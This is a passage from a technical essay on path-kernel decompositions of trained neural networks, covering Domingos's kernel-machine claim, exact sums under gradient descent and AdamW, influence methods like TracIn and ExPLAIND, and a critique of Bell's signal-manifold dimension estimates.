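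a_i(x) = −∫₀ᵀ r_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt / K_path(x, x_i)

The trained network's output is then Σ_i a_i(x) K_path(x, x_i) + f(x;θ_0). This step is exact under gradient flow as long as no path kernel value is zero. But a_i(x) is an average of −r_i weighted by the kernel between x_i and the test input x, so it depends on x. The initial network's output f(x;θ_0), which replaces the constant b, also depends on x.

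Domingos acknowledges both differences. He argues that the coefficients still act as example weights, and notes in the slides for his talk *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines* that they "depend on x, but only through kernels". However, once the coefficients may depend on x, this form hardly restricts the model. Any function g(x) can be written as a(x)K(x, x_1), with a(x) = g(x)/K(x, x_1), wherever the kernel is not zero. All the information is in the particular integrals, which the path sum already contains.

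In the worked example, if training stops at t = 2, when the error has fallen to 0.034, the training image's coefficient is 0.29 at the test input (1, 0) and 0.24 at (0, 1). If training continues to t = 10, the coefficients fall to 0.047 and 0.037, although the network hardly changes. The path kernel keeps growing with training time even when little error remains, and the coefficients shrink to offset this growth.

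Treating the coefficients as constants also gives the wrong input gradient. At (1, 0) and t = 2, the path kernel's slope along q is 1.09. Multiplying this slope by the coefficient gives a learned change of 0.31 in the response to q, but the correct value is 0.26 because the coefficient also changes along q.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (*Can neural networks extrapolate?*, 2022) also find the dependence on x hard to interpret, and recommend stopping before the averaging. At each moment, the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, with kernel K_t and coefficients −r_i(t) that are the same for every test input. The trained network is the initial network plus the accumulated output of these machines. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) similarly represents a network trained in finite steps as an ensemble of kernel machines.

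These combine into a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients if the kernel stays constant. In that case K_path = T · K_0 and a_i = c_i(T)/T, which again gives the closed-form solution for the linearised network. They also combine this way if each r_i stays constant during training. Otherwise, how close the network comes to a kernel machine depends on how much the kernel changes while the errors are still large.

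Domingos also gives a version that puts r_i inside the integral, so that every coefficient is −1, and calls the result a loss-weighted path kernel. The coefficients then no longer depend on x, but the loss-weighted path kernel is generally not symmetric, because swapping two training examples replaces the error on one with the error on the other. It is therefore generally not a kernel in the usual sense.

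*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) avoids this problem with a "loss path kernel", which is symmetric because it integrates the dot product of two loss gradients instead of two output gradients. By the same derivation as before, the change in the loss on a test example is minus the sum of its loss path kernels with the training examples. This is a true kernel expansion with fixed coefficients, but it describes the loss rather than the output and requires the test example's label.

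This kernel depends on the training set because the training path does. In an ordinary kernel machine, the kernel is usually chosen in advance and the data determine only the coefficients. Domingos plays down this difference. He argues that gradient descent only selects among predefined features, which are the gradients of a predefined function. He takes this as a reason to doubt that deep networks discover new representations of the data.

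But the gradients are evaluated at weights that training has changed. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* shows the effect in a network that learns to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it. For each of several fixed inputs, the paper finds the 100 training points with the highest normalised kernel value. As training progressed, more of these neighbours shared the input's label, until most of them did. It seems odd to describe a network's features as predefined if the network learns which inputs count as similar.

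The same paper finds that a linear classifier on the trained network's parameter gradients can separate the two classes, and takes this as support for the kernel view. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Courtois and colleagues point out that if the last layer is linear, the output's derivatives with respect to that layer's weights are the layer's inputs, so the output is a linear function of the network's parameter gradient. A linear classifier on the gradients can therefore separate the training classes for any such network that classifies its training data correctly.

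### Does the identity limit extrapolation?

Domingos uses the kernel view to explain why deep networks are brittle. In high dimensions, kernel estimators are expected to get worse quickly as the test input moves away from the nearest training example. In *Uncovering secrets of the “black box”* (2020), an interview with his department, the University of Washington's Allen School, he says this helps explain why a minor change can make a network label a car as an ostrich.

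Neither conclusion follows from the identity alone. A linear model trained by gradient flow also satisfies it, with the kernel x · x′. If the target is also linear and the training inputs span the input space, the trained model is correct at any distance from the data. The identity holds whether or not the kernel falls with distance. A network is brittle, in the sense that a small input change has a large effect, only if the initial response is large or the kernel is steep enough along the path, and one has to measure both.

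Courtois and colleagues tested extrapolation on tasks of increasing difficulty. In one of the simpler tasks, a network had to classify sequences of 64 zeros and ones, each containing exactly two ones, by whether position 32 lay between the two ones. After full-batch gradient descent on 1,024 examples, it was correct on all 2,016 possible sequences. When the sequences had more than two ones, networks trained in the same way became less accurate outside the training set, but switching to the Adam optimiser fixed this.

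A harder task was filling in a shape from its outline. Along a single row of pixels, this means tracking whether the number of outline pixels so far is odd or even. Courtois and colleagues designed a convolutional network that can represent this rule exactly. One version, trained on rows with 10 ones, had an error of only 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. But training did not converge when one convolution had a slightly larger filter. With additional convolutions, the error was about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 ones and 10⁻² on rows with 20.

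For whole images, the network was a U-Net, a standard convolutional network that outputs an image, trained on 10,000 outlines. Its filled-in shapes had a 99.8% overlap with the correct ones (the area shared by the two shapes divided by their combined area). On one far more complicated outline, the overlap was 51%.

Courtois and colleagues see these results as support for Domingos, since the networks seem to learn by similarity and have no guarantee outside the training data. They are right about the guarantee, but the identity cannot explain why one network extrapolated and another did not, because it would hold for both under gradient flow. An explanation would have to come from the kernels. They could not compute the kernel for the U-Net because it required too much computation, and they trained the U-Net with an optimiser that their version of the identity does not cover.

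A smaller example from *On Interpolation Formulas* shows the cause of the failure. A network with six ReLU units learns the line 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If all six thresholds start at 1, the test loss falls steadily. If one starts at 2 instead, the test loss remains higher. This unit is off for every training input, so its parameter gradient is always zero during training and its weights never change. Beyond x = 2 the unit switches on and adds its initial output weight to the slope, much as frozen weights do in directions where the data never vary. If that output weight had started at zero, the unit would have added no error. The error therefore comes from the initial network, the only term in the path sum that does not involve comparison with training examples.

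The paper also reports that a network trained on handwritten digits recognised printed versions of the digits 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the kernel between the printed and handwritten digits was larger. The kernel may therefore help identify inputs on which a network is likely to fail, though this comparison used only ten printed images per digit.

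### Other ways to divide the credit

The path sum multiplies each example's push on the weights by the test input's parameter gradient at the same moment. This seems natural, but other exact divisions exist. LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023), in *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, start from the identity

f(x;θ_T) − f(x;θ_0) = g(x) · (θ_T − θ_0)

g(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇_θ f(x; θ_0 + s(θ_T − θ_0)) ds

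where g(x) is the parameter gradient averaged along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. They call its entries average tangent features. The identity is the fundamental theorem of calculus again, applied to a line between two sets of weights instead of two images. It is exact for a smooth network whatever path the weights took, and in the lazy regime, where g(x) is close to the initial parameter gradient, it reduces to the linearised network.

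LeJeune and Alemohammad use this identity to motivate a simplified model of feature learning. We can also use it to assign credit, because the displacement of the weights is a sum over training examples:

θ_T − θ_0 = Σ_i d_i, with d_i = −∫₀ᵀ r_i(t) ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_t) dt

This is why Domingos describes a trained network's weights as a superposition of its training examples. The learned change at x is then Σ_i g(x) · d_i, so example i contributes g(x) · d_i. Differentiating this term with respect to x gives the example's contribution to the input gradient.

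We can compare the two divisions using the network v(w · x), with initial weights v = 1 and w = (0, 0). We train it on image A = (1, 0) with target 1 until it fits, and then only on image B = (0, 1), also with target 1. The response to q is vw₂. Training on A raises v to 1.272 but leaves w₂ at 0, so this response stays at 0. Training on B then raises v to 1.448 and w₂ to 0.691, which brings the response to 1. The path sum gives A a share of 0 and B a share of 1.

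The straight-line division uses the derivatives of vw₂ with respect to (v, w₁, w₂), which are (w₂, 0, v). Their average along the line is (0.345, 0, 1.224). Image A raised v by 0.272, so its share is 0.345 × 0.272 = 0.094, and B has the remaining 0.906. Both divisions add up to exactly 1. They differ because A raised v, which made each later increase in w₂ add more to vw₂. The path sum assigns this joint effect entirely to B, which came last, whereas the straight-line division splits it between A and B.

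Both divisions are exact, but the path sum is preferable for two reasons. First, an example's share in the path sum cannot change after training stops using that example. In the straight-line division, by contrast, A's share was 0 when training on A ended and rose to 0.094 while the network trained only on B. Second, the straight line depends on how the weights are parameterised. Describing the same training run with log v instead of v changes the line and the resulting shares, but does not affect the path sum.

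The straight line is useful mainly because, once the vectors d_i are stored, one can compute the shares for a new test input from the initial and final weights alone. But each d_i is as large as the network, so this is feasible only for small networks or a few examples.

### What happens if an example is removed

A share in the path sum describes an example's contribution in one particular training run. It generally differs from how much retraining the network without that example would change the output, because removing the example changes the path of the weights, and with it the kernel and the errors on all the other examples.

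For instance, suppose the training set in the original worked example, where w starts at (0, 1), contains two copies of the training image (1, 0). The weights follow the same path as before at twice the speed, and each copy contributes (0.5, 0.136), half of the learned change in the input gradient. If we remove either copy and train to convergence, the learned change is still (1, 0.272), because the other copy produces all of it.

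Now suppose that the two copies have conflicting targets, 0 and 2. Their errors add up to the same total as if both targets were 1, so the weights again follow the same path. At the end of training, the network outputs 1 on the image and the two errors are 1 and −1. The two examples' gradients then cancel, so the network stops changing, but one example's share of the response to p keeps rising by about 2.24 per unit of time while the other's falls at the same rate. The effect of removing an example does not keep growing. Without the copy whose target is 0, training would end with an input gradient of (2, 1.60) instead of (1, 1.272).

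An example can also affect the response when its share is zero. Take the images A and B again, with w starting at (0, 0), but stop training on B after half a unit of time. The response to q is then 0.59, and A's share in the path sum is exactly zero. Without A, the same amount of training on B would bring the response only to 0.43. Training on A had raised v, which made the kernel larger and sped up learning from B. The path sum counts this effect in B's share.

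To find out what difference an example made, one has to retrain without it or estimate how the whole path would have changed.

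## Path sums under finite steps, mini-batches and AdamW

The path sum assumes gradient flow, where the weights move continuously and every training example contributes to their movement at every moment. Real optimisers move the weights in finite steps, usually compute each step from a small batch of examples, and often add momentum, rescaling and weight decay. An exact sum still exists in all these cases, but it takes more computation, and a single example's share becomes harder to interpret.

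### Averaging over a finite step

Suppose that step s takes the weights from θ_s to θ_{s+1}, and let θ_s(u) = θ_s + u(θ_{s+1} − θ_s) be the point a fraction u of the way along. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

f(x;θ_{s+1}) − f(x;θ_s) = g_s(x) · (θ_{s+1} − θ_s)

g_s(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇_θ f(x;θ_s(u)) du

For full-batch gradient descent, the displacement θ_{s+1} − θ_s is −η Σ_i r_i(s) ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_s). Substituting this and adding up N steps gives

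f(x;θ_N) = f(x;θ_0) − η Σ_s Σ_i r_i(s) g_s(x) · ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_s)

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* derives this formula and calls the dot product in it the exact path kernel. The formula averages the test input's parameter gradient over the whole step because the output at x changes as the weights move. It evaluates the training gradients at the start of the step because the optimiser computed them there. The formula holds for any step size, even one so large that training diverges.

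We can check it on the network v(w · x), which starts at v = 1 and w = (0, 1) and trains on the image (1, 0) with target 1. We take two steps with η = 0.5 and the squared loss. In the first step, r = −1 and w₁ moves to 0.5. In the second, r = −0.5, v moves to 1.125 and w₁ moves to 0.75. The response to p is vw₁, so it ends at 0.84375.

If we evaluate the test gradient only at the start of each step, the two steps contribute 0.5 and 0.3125. Their sum is 0.8125, which is 0.03125 less than the exact total of 0.84375. The difference comes from the second step, during which v and w₁ both grow. Averaged over that step, the derivative of vw₁ with respect to (v, w₁) is (0.625, 1.0625) instead of (0.5, 1). Its dot product with the displacement (0.125, 0.25) is 0.34375, and adding the first step's 0.5 gives the exact total.

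With this correction, the sum matches the path that the weights took, but that path differs from gradient flow. At training time t = 1, gradient flow would have reached an input gradient of about (0.738, 1.180), whereas the two finite steps reached (0.844, 1.125). They differ because gradient flow keeps v² − w₁² at its initial value of 1, while a finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²r². With η = 1, the first step reduces it to zero, so training at that learning rate ended at (1, 1) instead of (1, 1.272).

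The straight segment between θ_s and θ_{s+1} is a convention. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence* points out that changing the weights one at a time would give the same output. However, the examples' shares of that output can differ. Suppose a step raises two weights whose product enters the output, and a different example is responsible for each increase. A straight segment splits the weights' joint effect evenly between the two examples, while changing one weight after the other credits it to the example responsible for the second change. The difference in shares shrinks with the square of the step size, so it matters only for large steps.

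### How many points each step needs

In practice, one approximates the average by evaluating the gradient at several points along the step. With ten evenly spaced points beginning at the start of each step, the worked example gives 0.8406, with a tenth of the error from using one point. Evaluating the gradient only at the midpoint of each step would give the exact average here, because this network's parameter gradient is linear in the weights. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump partway along a step, so the midpoint gradient may not equal the average.

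*An Exact Kernel Equivalence* first tests the formula on three Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, each with 1,000 training points. The network had one hidden ReLU layer and was trained by full-batch gradient descent. With 100 points per step, the sum matched the network's outputs to within machine precision, and a plot for 100 test points shows extremely close agreement.

A second experiment used a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with the weights saved after every step, and compared 1, 10 and 200 points per step. The match was very sensitive to this number. One point, the number used in earlier path-kernel calculations, was not enough, but 200 points gave a close match. The comparison is visual, so it doesn't establish how many points are needed.

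Both experiments compare outputs. For smooth networks, differentiating the formula with respect to x gives an exact sum for the input gradient, but the kernel's slope may vary more along a step than the kernel itself, in which case the calculation needs more points. For ReLU networks, one must add the jumps at region boundaries here too.

The Gaussian clusters also provide evidence on Domingos's argument about brittleness, which relied on kernels that compare nearby inputs. In most directions, the kernel values were larger and more stable further from the training data. For test inputs at the cluster centres, the values were also not proportional to the distance from each training point.

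### When the exact sum is a kernel machine

The exact formula averages the test input's gradient but not the training input's, so swapping the two inputs changes the dot product. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence* restores symmetry by labelling each input as training or not and using that label to choose the type of gradient. This gives a true kernel on labelled inputs, but a test input identical to a training input can have different kernel values from it.

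With this definition, each training step adds one kernel machine with coefficients −ηr_i(s). As under gradient flow, these machines combine into a single one with fixed coefficients if the initial output is the same for every input and the loss derivatives stay constant during training.

The paper meets the second condition for cross-entropy by including the softmax and the logarithm in the network. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. This is correct, but it moves the changing factor into the kernel. With two classes and a single logit z, the parameter gradient of log P, where P is the probability of the correct class, is 1 − P times the gradient of z, up to a sign. As P rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, exactly as the loss derivative would if the softmax were part of the loss.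 A well-fitted example still stops contributing, because its kernel values shrink. The squared loss has no such rearrangement.

The paper sets all last-layer weights to zero before training to make the initial output constant. This removes the initial response, but not the influence of the random starting weights. For example, if the network v(w · x) starts at v = 0 and w = (1, 1) and is trained by gradient flow on the image (1, 0) with target 1, its input gradient ends at (1, 0.786). The path sum attributes all of this gradient to the training image, including the response to the second pixel, even though that pixel was dark in the image and its weight w₂ never changed. If w₂ had started at −1, the response to that pixel would have been −0.786, so its sign came from the random initial weight, not from the training image.

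### Random batches

With mini-batches, the inner sum at each step runs only over the examples in that step's batch. The formula remains exact for the actual training run. The order of the batches affects the shares because it affects the path.

Mini-batches can also change the response itself. Suppose the training set is again two copies of the image (1, 0) with conflicting targets 0 and 2. Full-batch gradient flow stops at v = 1.272 and w₁ = 0.786, where the two errors cancel. If training then continues on one copy at a time, in random order, with η = 0.1, the error at each step is close to 1 or −1. The weights therefore keep moving, and each step multiplies v² − w₁² by roughly 0.99. After several hundred steps, v and w₁ are almost equal. Their product stays near 1, so both are near 1, and the response to the dark pixel has fallen from 1.272 to about 1. Batch noise has removed the amplification,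 although the data and the average loss are the same.

Instead of following one run, we can ask about the average over all random choices of batches. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* approximates stochastic gradient descent by a continuous random process Z_t:

dZ_t = −∇L(Z_t) dt + √η Σ(Z_t)^(1/2) dW_t

Here L is the average training loss, Σ is the covariance matrix of the mini-batch gradient, and W_t is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. The paper proves that the network's expected output equals its initial output plus the expected path sum along Z_t, with an error of order η. The proof requires the loss and the output to be smooth in the weights, so it covers a ReLU network only while no hidden unit switches on or off. Such switches may happen repeatedly during training.

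The same paper argues that after convergence, the remaining error lies close to the functions with eigenvalue zero, which the final kernel cannot change. The proof uses the loss over the entire data distribution instead of a finite training set, so the theorem covers what the network fails to learn even with unlimited data. It does not cover errors from having too few examples.

Morel, Guo and He (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, work out the terms of order η. For full-batch gradient descent, the weights follow the modified flow

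dθ/dt = −∇L − (η/2) ∇²L ∇L

up to an error of order η², where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the start of the worked example with η = 0.5, the extra term changes the rates of v and w₁ from 0 and 1 to −0.25 and 1.25. This agrees with the comparison above, in which finite steps produced a larger response to the first pixel and a smaller one to the second.

In the path sum, this term adds a second kernel, ∇_θ f(x;θ) · ∇²L ∇_θ f(x_i;θ), multiplied by η/2. ∇²L depends on every training example, so one example's share of the correction depends on all the others. Random batches add another term, which depends on Σ and on the second derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights. This additional term has no natural division among the training examples because it is not weighted by any individual example's loss derivative.

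Morel and colleagues checked the error orders numerically. The error of the path sum shrank in proportion to η, and in proportion to η² after they subtracted the curvature term. The scaling was the same for stochastic gradient descent across 20 independent runs.

They also bound how far a single run can deviate from the average. This bound shrinks only as √η, and its constant grows exponentially with training time. For η = 0.0001, √η is a hundred times larger than η, so the variation between runs may well exceed the corrections to their average. The averaged formulas are therefore better for describing what a training procedure tends to produce than for explaining one particular network, which is better done with the exact sum along that network's own path.

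### Momentum, rescaling and weight decay

Most large networks train with AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. Adam replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, and divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, extend the exact sum to this optimiser:

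f(x;θ_N) = f(x;θ_0) − Σ_s Σ_i g_s(x) · p_{s,i} − Σ_s g_s(x) · ηλθ_s

p_{s,i} = Σ_j a_{s,j} r_i(j) ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_j) / (√h_s + ε)

The vector p_{s,i} is example i's part of step s. Its sum runs over the steps j ≤ s whose batch contained the example, with momentum weights a_{s,j} = η(1 − β)β^(s−j)/(1 − β^(s+1)). The vector h_s is the running average of squared gradients, with the standard correction for starting at zero. The division is done separately for each network weight, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The strength of weight decay is λ and, as before, g_s(x) is the test gradient averaged over the step.

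With momentum, an example keeps contributing after its batch has passed. At β = 0.9, the weight of an old gradient halves about every seven steps, and as it decays, the gradient is paired with test gradients from later points on the path. The rule that an example's share stops changing once training stops using it therefore holds only approximately.

The last sum, like the penalty term in Domingos's formula, is not attributed to any training example. It includes the gradual decay of the initial response in directions where the data never vary.

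Rescaling makes the shares harder to interpret, because the vector h_s depends on the gradients of all the examples but the formula treats it as fixed. Suppose that at the first step, two examples have loss gradients of 3 and −1 with respect to some weight. The total is 2, and Adam divides it by its own size, so the weight moves by −η. The formula gives the first example a share of −1.5η and the second a share of 0.5η. Without the second example, the total would be 3 and the weight would still move by −η, even though that example's share is half the size of the step.

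*On Interpolation Formulas* also covers these optimisers on average over random batches. For gradient descent with momentum, the error is again of order η. For Adam it is of order √η, and the theorem requires (1 − β)/η to grow more slowly than 1/η as the learning rate η shrinks. Keeping β fixed at the common value of 0.9 does not meet this condition, because the ratio then grows as fast as 1/η. The result of Eichin and colleagues has no such condition because it follows a single run.

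### Accuracy and findings of ExPLAIND

Eichin and colleagues compared the sum with three trained networks: a ResNet-9 (a small residual network) trained to distinguish dogs from cats, a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113, and a convolutional network trained on 5,120 handwritten digits. The table gives the share of inputs for which the sum and the network gave the same answer.

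| Network | Optimiser | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, dogs and cats | Gradient descent with momentum | 99.7% | 100% |
| Transformer, addition | AdamW | 74.8% | 100% |
| Convolutional, digits | AdamW | 99.8% | 100% |

With 100 points, the predicted probabilities were also nearly identical to the networks' own. Ten points were almost enough for the other two networks but not for the transformer, so the number of points has to be checked for each network.

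Each dot product is a sum over weights, so the path sum can be split by weight as well as by example and step. To test this, Eichin and colleagues ranked the digit network's weights by their contributions and zeroed the lowest-ranked 70–99%, leaving the output layer unpruned. Without any retraining, the pruned network's accuracy was comparable to that of a standard method that removes small weights and retrains after each round, and its output probabilities stayed closer to the original network's.

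Eichin and colleagues then used the sum to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The transformer reached nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800, when its test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939. The final layer contributed most during memorisation, and the attention and middle layers followed. Near the end, the input embeddings gained influence, and weight decay contributed more than the training examples. They conclude that the middle layers learn a general representation first and the outer layers then align with it.

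The sum alone would not establish this, because a layer can make a large contribution even if the solution does not need it. Eichin and colleagues therefore transplanted the trained attention layer and the first linear layer after it into new networks whose other weights were random. These networks generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase.

Their largest application is to EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens. At each of 37 checkpoints saved during its first training phase, they simulated a single training step on a new batch of 3,072 sequences and decomposed the resulting change in the loss on unseen text. The average change was −0.000605, and the decomposition reproduced it with an average error of about 0.00000004, less than a hundredth of a per cent of the change. Up to about step 60,000, most of the decrease in the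 loss came from the feed-forward layers, first those near the input and later those near the output. After that, the attention layers and the lower and middle layers gained influence.

This shows that the formula can decompose individual training steps of a language model very accurately. It does not reconstruct the model's training, because 37 simulated steps cannot exactly represent the many thousands between the checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues also grouped the contributions here by weight type and layer, so the results do not link the model's behaviour to particular training texts.

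None of these experiments concerns input directions, but in a smooth network the response to a fixed direction at x is also a differentiable function of the weights. Replacing f with this response in the formula gives an exact sum for the response under AdamW, again split by example, step or weight.

### Checkpoints instead of the full path

Few training runs save the weights after every step. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues published in 2020, works with dot products of loss gradients collected during training, and in practice one computes them at a handful of checkpoints. For a training example and a test example, the checkpoint version adds up

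η ∇_θ ℓ(x;θ_c) · ∇_θ ℓ(x_i;θ_c)

over the checkpoints θ_c. Each term estimates how much a step on the training example would lower the loss on the test example. To apply the same idea to the output or to a response, one replaces the first gradient accordingly.

This estimate drops the averaging within steps and treats the kernel and the errors as constant between checkpoints. It also ignores which batches contained the example and, in this form, leaves out momentum, rescaling and weight decay. The worked example shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. After two steps with η = 0.5, the learned change in the input gradient was (0.844, 0.125). Using the initial weights for both steps gives (1, 0), which misses the change for the second pixel. Using the weights after the first step instead gives (0.625, 0.25), which is twice the correct change for that pixel. A checkpoint from the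 end of a long run would contribute almost nothing, because the errors are close to zero by then.

Eichin and colleagues tested a less drastic shortcut on the digit network, this time trained for 100 steps, or five passes through the data. They kept only the 60 steps that most changed the loss on held-out images. Predictions from this partial sum were still nearly the same as the network's. However, agreement on the predicted digit is a lenient test and does not show that the individual shares were accurate.

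An exact sum does not necessarily predict the effect of removing training examples better than an approximation does. Eichin and colleagues retrained networks on random subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the new outputs. On dogs and cats, the correlation was 0.06 for the exact sum and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK, another gradient-based method. On digits, the exact sum did best when only 0.1% of the examples were missing, and TRAK did best otherwise. The researchers attribute the weak results partly to the exact sum describing one particular run, while the test concerns the average retrained network.

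### Storage and computation

Computing the exact sum requires either saving the weights at every step, and for AdamW also the running averages, or repeating the training run and computing the contributions along the way. For a language model, the storage alone makes the first option impractical. At the batch size that Eichin and colleagues used for EuroLLM-1.7B, training on 4 trillion tokens takes roughly 320,000 steps. Saving 1.7 billion weights after each step, at two bytes per weight, would take about a petabyte.

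Computation grows with the number of points per step. The digit network in the table trained for 20 steps, so with 100 points per step, explaining one test image takes 2,000 gradients for that image, plus the gradients of the training examples. In Eichin and colleagues' comparison, the exact sum took 170 seconds on this network, compared with 100 for TracIn and 114 for TRAK. Applying the method once to their small vision and transformer models took about 20 hours on an H200 GPU, while all the training and retraining took less than 5 hours on part of an older A100.

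Keeping every contribution separate would require one number for each combination of step, weight, training example and output, but this is usually unnecessary. To find how much a whole class of examples contributed to a response, one can add up their gradients first and take a single dot product per step, without losing accuracy. Eichin and colleagues did this for whole batches at EuroLLM's scale. With 100 points per step, each checkpoint took about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU.

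## Moving the test input and moving a training input

Each term of the path sum involves two inputs, the test input x and a training example x_j, and we can differentiate it with respect to either. If we move x and hold the trained weights fixed, we get the input gradient. If we move x_j, we get the training-input gradient, which measures how the prediction at x would have changed if we had trained the network on a slightly different version of x_j. The two gradients are easy to confuse because both have one entry per pixel.

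Bell's 2024 dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, uses training-input gradients to measure how many input directions a network responds to. The argument is in chapter 5, which extends the formula from *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. Bell describes the chapter as a paper submitted to a conference, but there appears to be no separately published version or reply, so the counterexamples and derivations below are our own.

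### The matrix G(x)

Bell starts from the exact path sum for finite steps and differentiates the terms that belong to example j with respect to x_j. Let k_s be the dot product of g_s(x), the test gradient averaged over step s, and the parameter gradient at x_j. The product rule gives

G_j(x) = −η Σ_s [k_s ∇r_j(s) + r_j(s) ∇k_s]

where both gradients on the right are with respect to x_j. Moving the training example changes the network's error on it, which gives the first term, and its kernel with the test input, which gives the second. Stacking these rows for all N training examples gives a matrix G(x) with one column per pixel. For MNIST, it has 60,000 rows and 784 columns for each of the ten outputs, and Bell adds the ten matrices together to simplify the calculation.

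Bell interprets the rank of G(x) as the dimension of the subspace on which the model treats the test input as lying. He writes that small input changes outside the span of G(x) "will have no effect on the models output". He uses the term "signal manifold" for the surface on which the model treats the data as lying, as distinct from the surface on which they lie in input space. He estimates the signal manifold's dimension by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in G(x). The estimate is 2 to 3 for three Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, about 94 for MNIST and about 1,064 for CIFAR.

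### Directions outside the span can still matter

Suppose a linear model f(x;w) = w · x takes two-pixel images, starts with zero weights, and trains for one step with η = 1 on the image x_1 = (1, 0) with target 1. The error is −1, so the step sets w to x_1, and the trained model computes x_1 · x. The derivative of this output is x_1 with respect to the test input x, and x with respect to the training input x_1.

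At the test input x = (1, 1), G(x) therefore has the single row (1, 1). Moving x by (1, −1), which is orthogonal to that row, takes x to (2, 0) and raises the output from 1 to 2. According to Bell's claim, moving x in an orthogonal direction should not affect the output.

The prediction at (1, 1) does stay the same when the training image moves along (1, −1). If x_1 had been (1.1, −0.1), the trained model would still output 1 at (1, 1). The mismatch is complete at the test input (0, 1), where G(x) is (0, 1). The model ignores that direction, and the span of G(x) leaves out (1, 0), the direction of the only pixel the model responds to.

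Longer training does not fix this. Under gradient flow, the weights converge to x_1/‖x_1‖², and the gradient with respect to the training input is (−1, 1) when the test input is (1, 1). This gradient is orthogonal to (1, 1), yet moving the test input from (1, 1) to (2, 2) doubles the output.

The claim does hold for some models, such as one whose initial output is zero and whose fixed kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, as the Laplace kernel does. Shifting the test input and all the training inputs by the same amount then leaves the prediction unchanged. The gradient with respect to the test input therefore equals minus the sum of the training-input gradients, so the prediction has no first-order response to moving the test input in a direction orthogonal to all of the training-input gradients. But the tangent kernel of a very wide, fully connected network with Gaussian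 weights depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, which a shift changes.

### Holding the later weights fixed

G(x) is incomplete even as a formula for the training-input gradient. Bell differentiates only the terms that belong to example j and treats the weights at each step as constants. In an actual training run, moving a training image changes the first step that uses it and therefore all the later weights, which in turn change the later errors and kernels, including those of other examples.

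The smallest example has one weight and one pixel. Let f(x;w) = wx, with w starting at 0, and take two steps with η = 0.5 on the training input x_1 with target 1. The first step gives w = 0.5x_1 and the second gives

w = x_1 − 0.25x_1³

At x_1 = 1 the derivative of this weight is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is also the training-input gradient at the test input x = 1. Bell's formula gives 0.5 from the first step and 0 from the second. It leaves out an indirect effect of increasing x_1, which makes the first step larger and so leaves less error for the second step to correct. This effect reduces the derivative by 0.25.

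The discrepancy grows with training. After ten steps, the true derivative is about −0.98 and the formula gives −3.00. After a hundred steps, the true derivative has settled at −1, but the formula gives −48 and keeps falling by 0.5 with each step.

This happens because, for the squared loss, ∇r_j is the network's input gradient at the training example, which does not vanish when the error does. Every step after convergence therefore adds another −ηk_s∇r_j to row j, so the spectrum of G(x), and hence any count of its components, can depend on how long training continued after the network had fitted its data. If the training example were actually changed, later steps would correct for the change and these contributions would not accumulate. With cross-entropy, ∇r_j shrinks as the network fits the example, so row j grows much more slowly.

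### Counting dimensions

Bell reports that G(x) has full rank in practice for MNIST, so no direction is orthogonal to all of its rows. Even if the no-effect claim were true, it would therefore not exclude any direction.

The rank is full even though many MNIST pixels are black in every image. If a black corner pixel in one training digit were slightly brighter, the network's output on that digit would change through the pixel's weights, which keep their random initial values. This would change the error on the digit, and so change what the network learns. The training-input gradient can therefore have a component along a pixel that never varies in the data.

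The reported dimensions therefore depend entirely on the 95% cut-off. This cut-off ranks directions by how much the prediction would change if the training examples moved along them, rather than how much it changes when the test input moves. At the test input (0, 1) in the linear example, one component explains all of G(x), but the model does not respond when the test input moves along that component.

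To first order, a network with ten outputs responds to at most ten independent input directions at x, because any direction orthogonal to all ten output gradients has no effect. A count of 94 therefore cannot be the number of independent directions that an MNIST classifier responds to around one image. The count could still describe larger movements, or how responses vary between images, but either would require a different measurement.

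Adding up the ten output matrices causes a further problem if the outputs are logits. Raising all ten logits equally changes their sum but none of the predicted probabilities. The summed matrix could also miss a direction that lowers the logit for class 4 and raises the logit for class 9 by the same amount, because this changes the probabilities but leaves the sum the same.

Melamed and colleagues counted 153 principal components in the MNIST images and 216 in the CIFAR images. Bell's count is lower for MNIST and about five times higher for CIFAR. The higher count is possible because a network can use low-variance directions, but it does not fit a simple picture in which the network uses only a small part of the variation in its data.

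In the toy problem, the centres of the three clusters lie in a plane, so two directions are enough to tell them apart. This looks more favourable, but a linear model trained with the squared loss would also produce a count of at most 2 on any data, even if the targets depended on a hundred pixels. For this model, k_s in Bell's formula is x · x_j and its gradient is x, so every row is a combination of the test input and the sum of the weight vectors over all steps, and the rank is at most 2.

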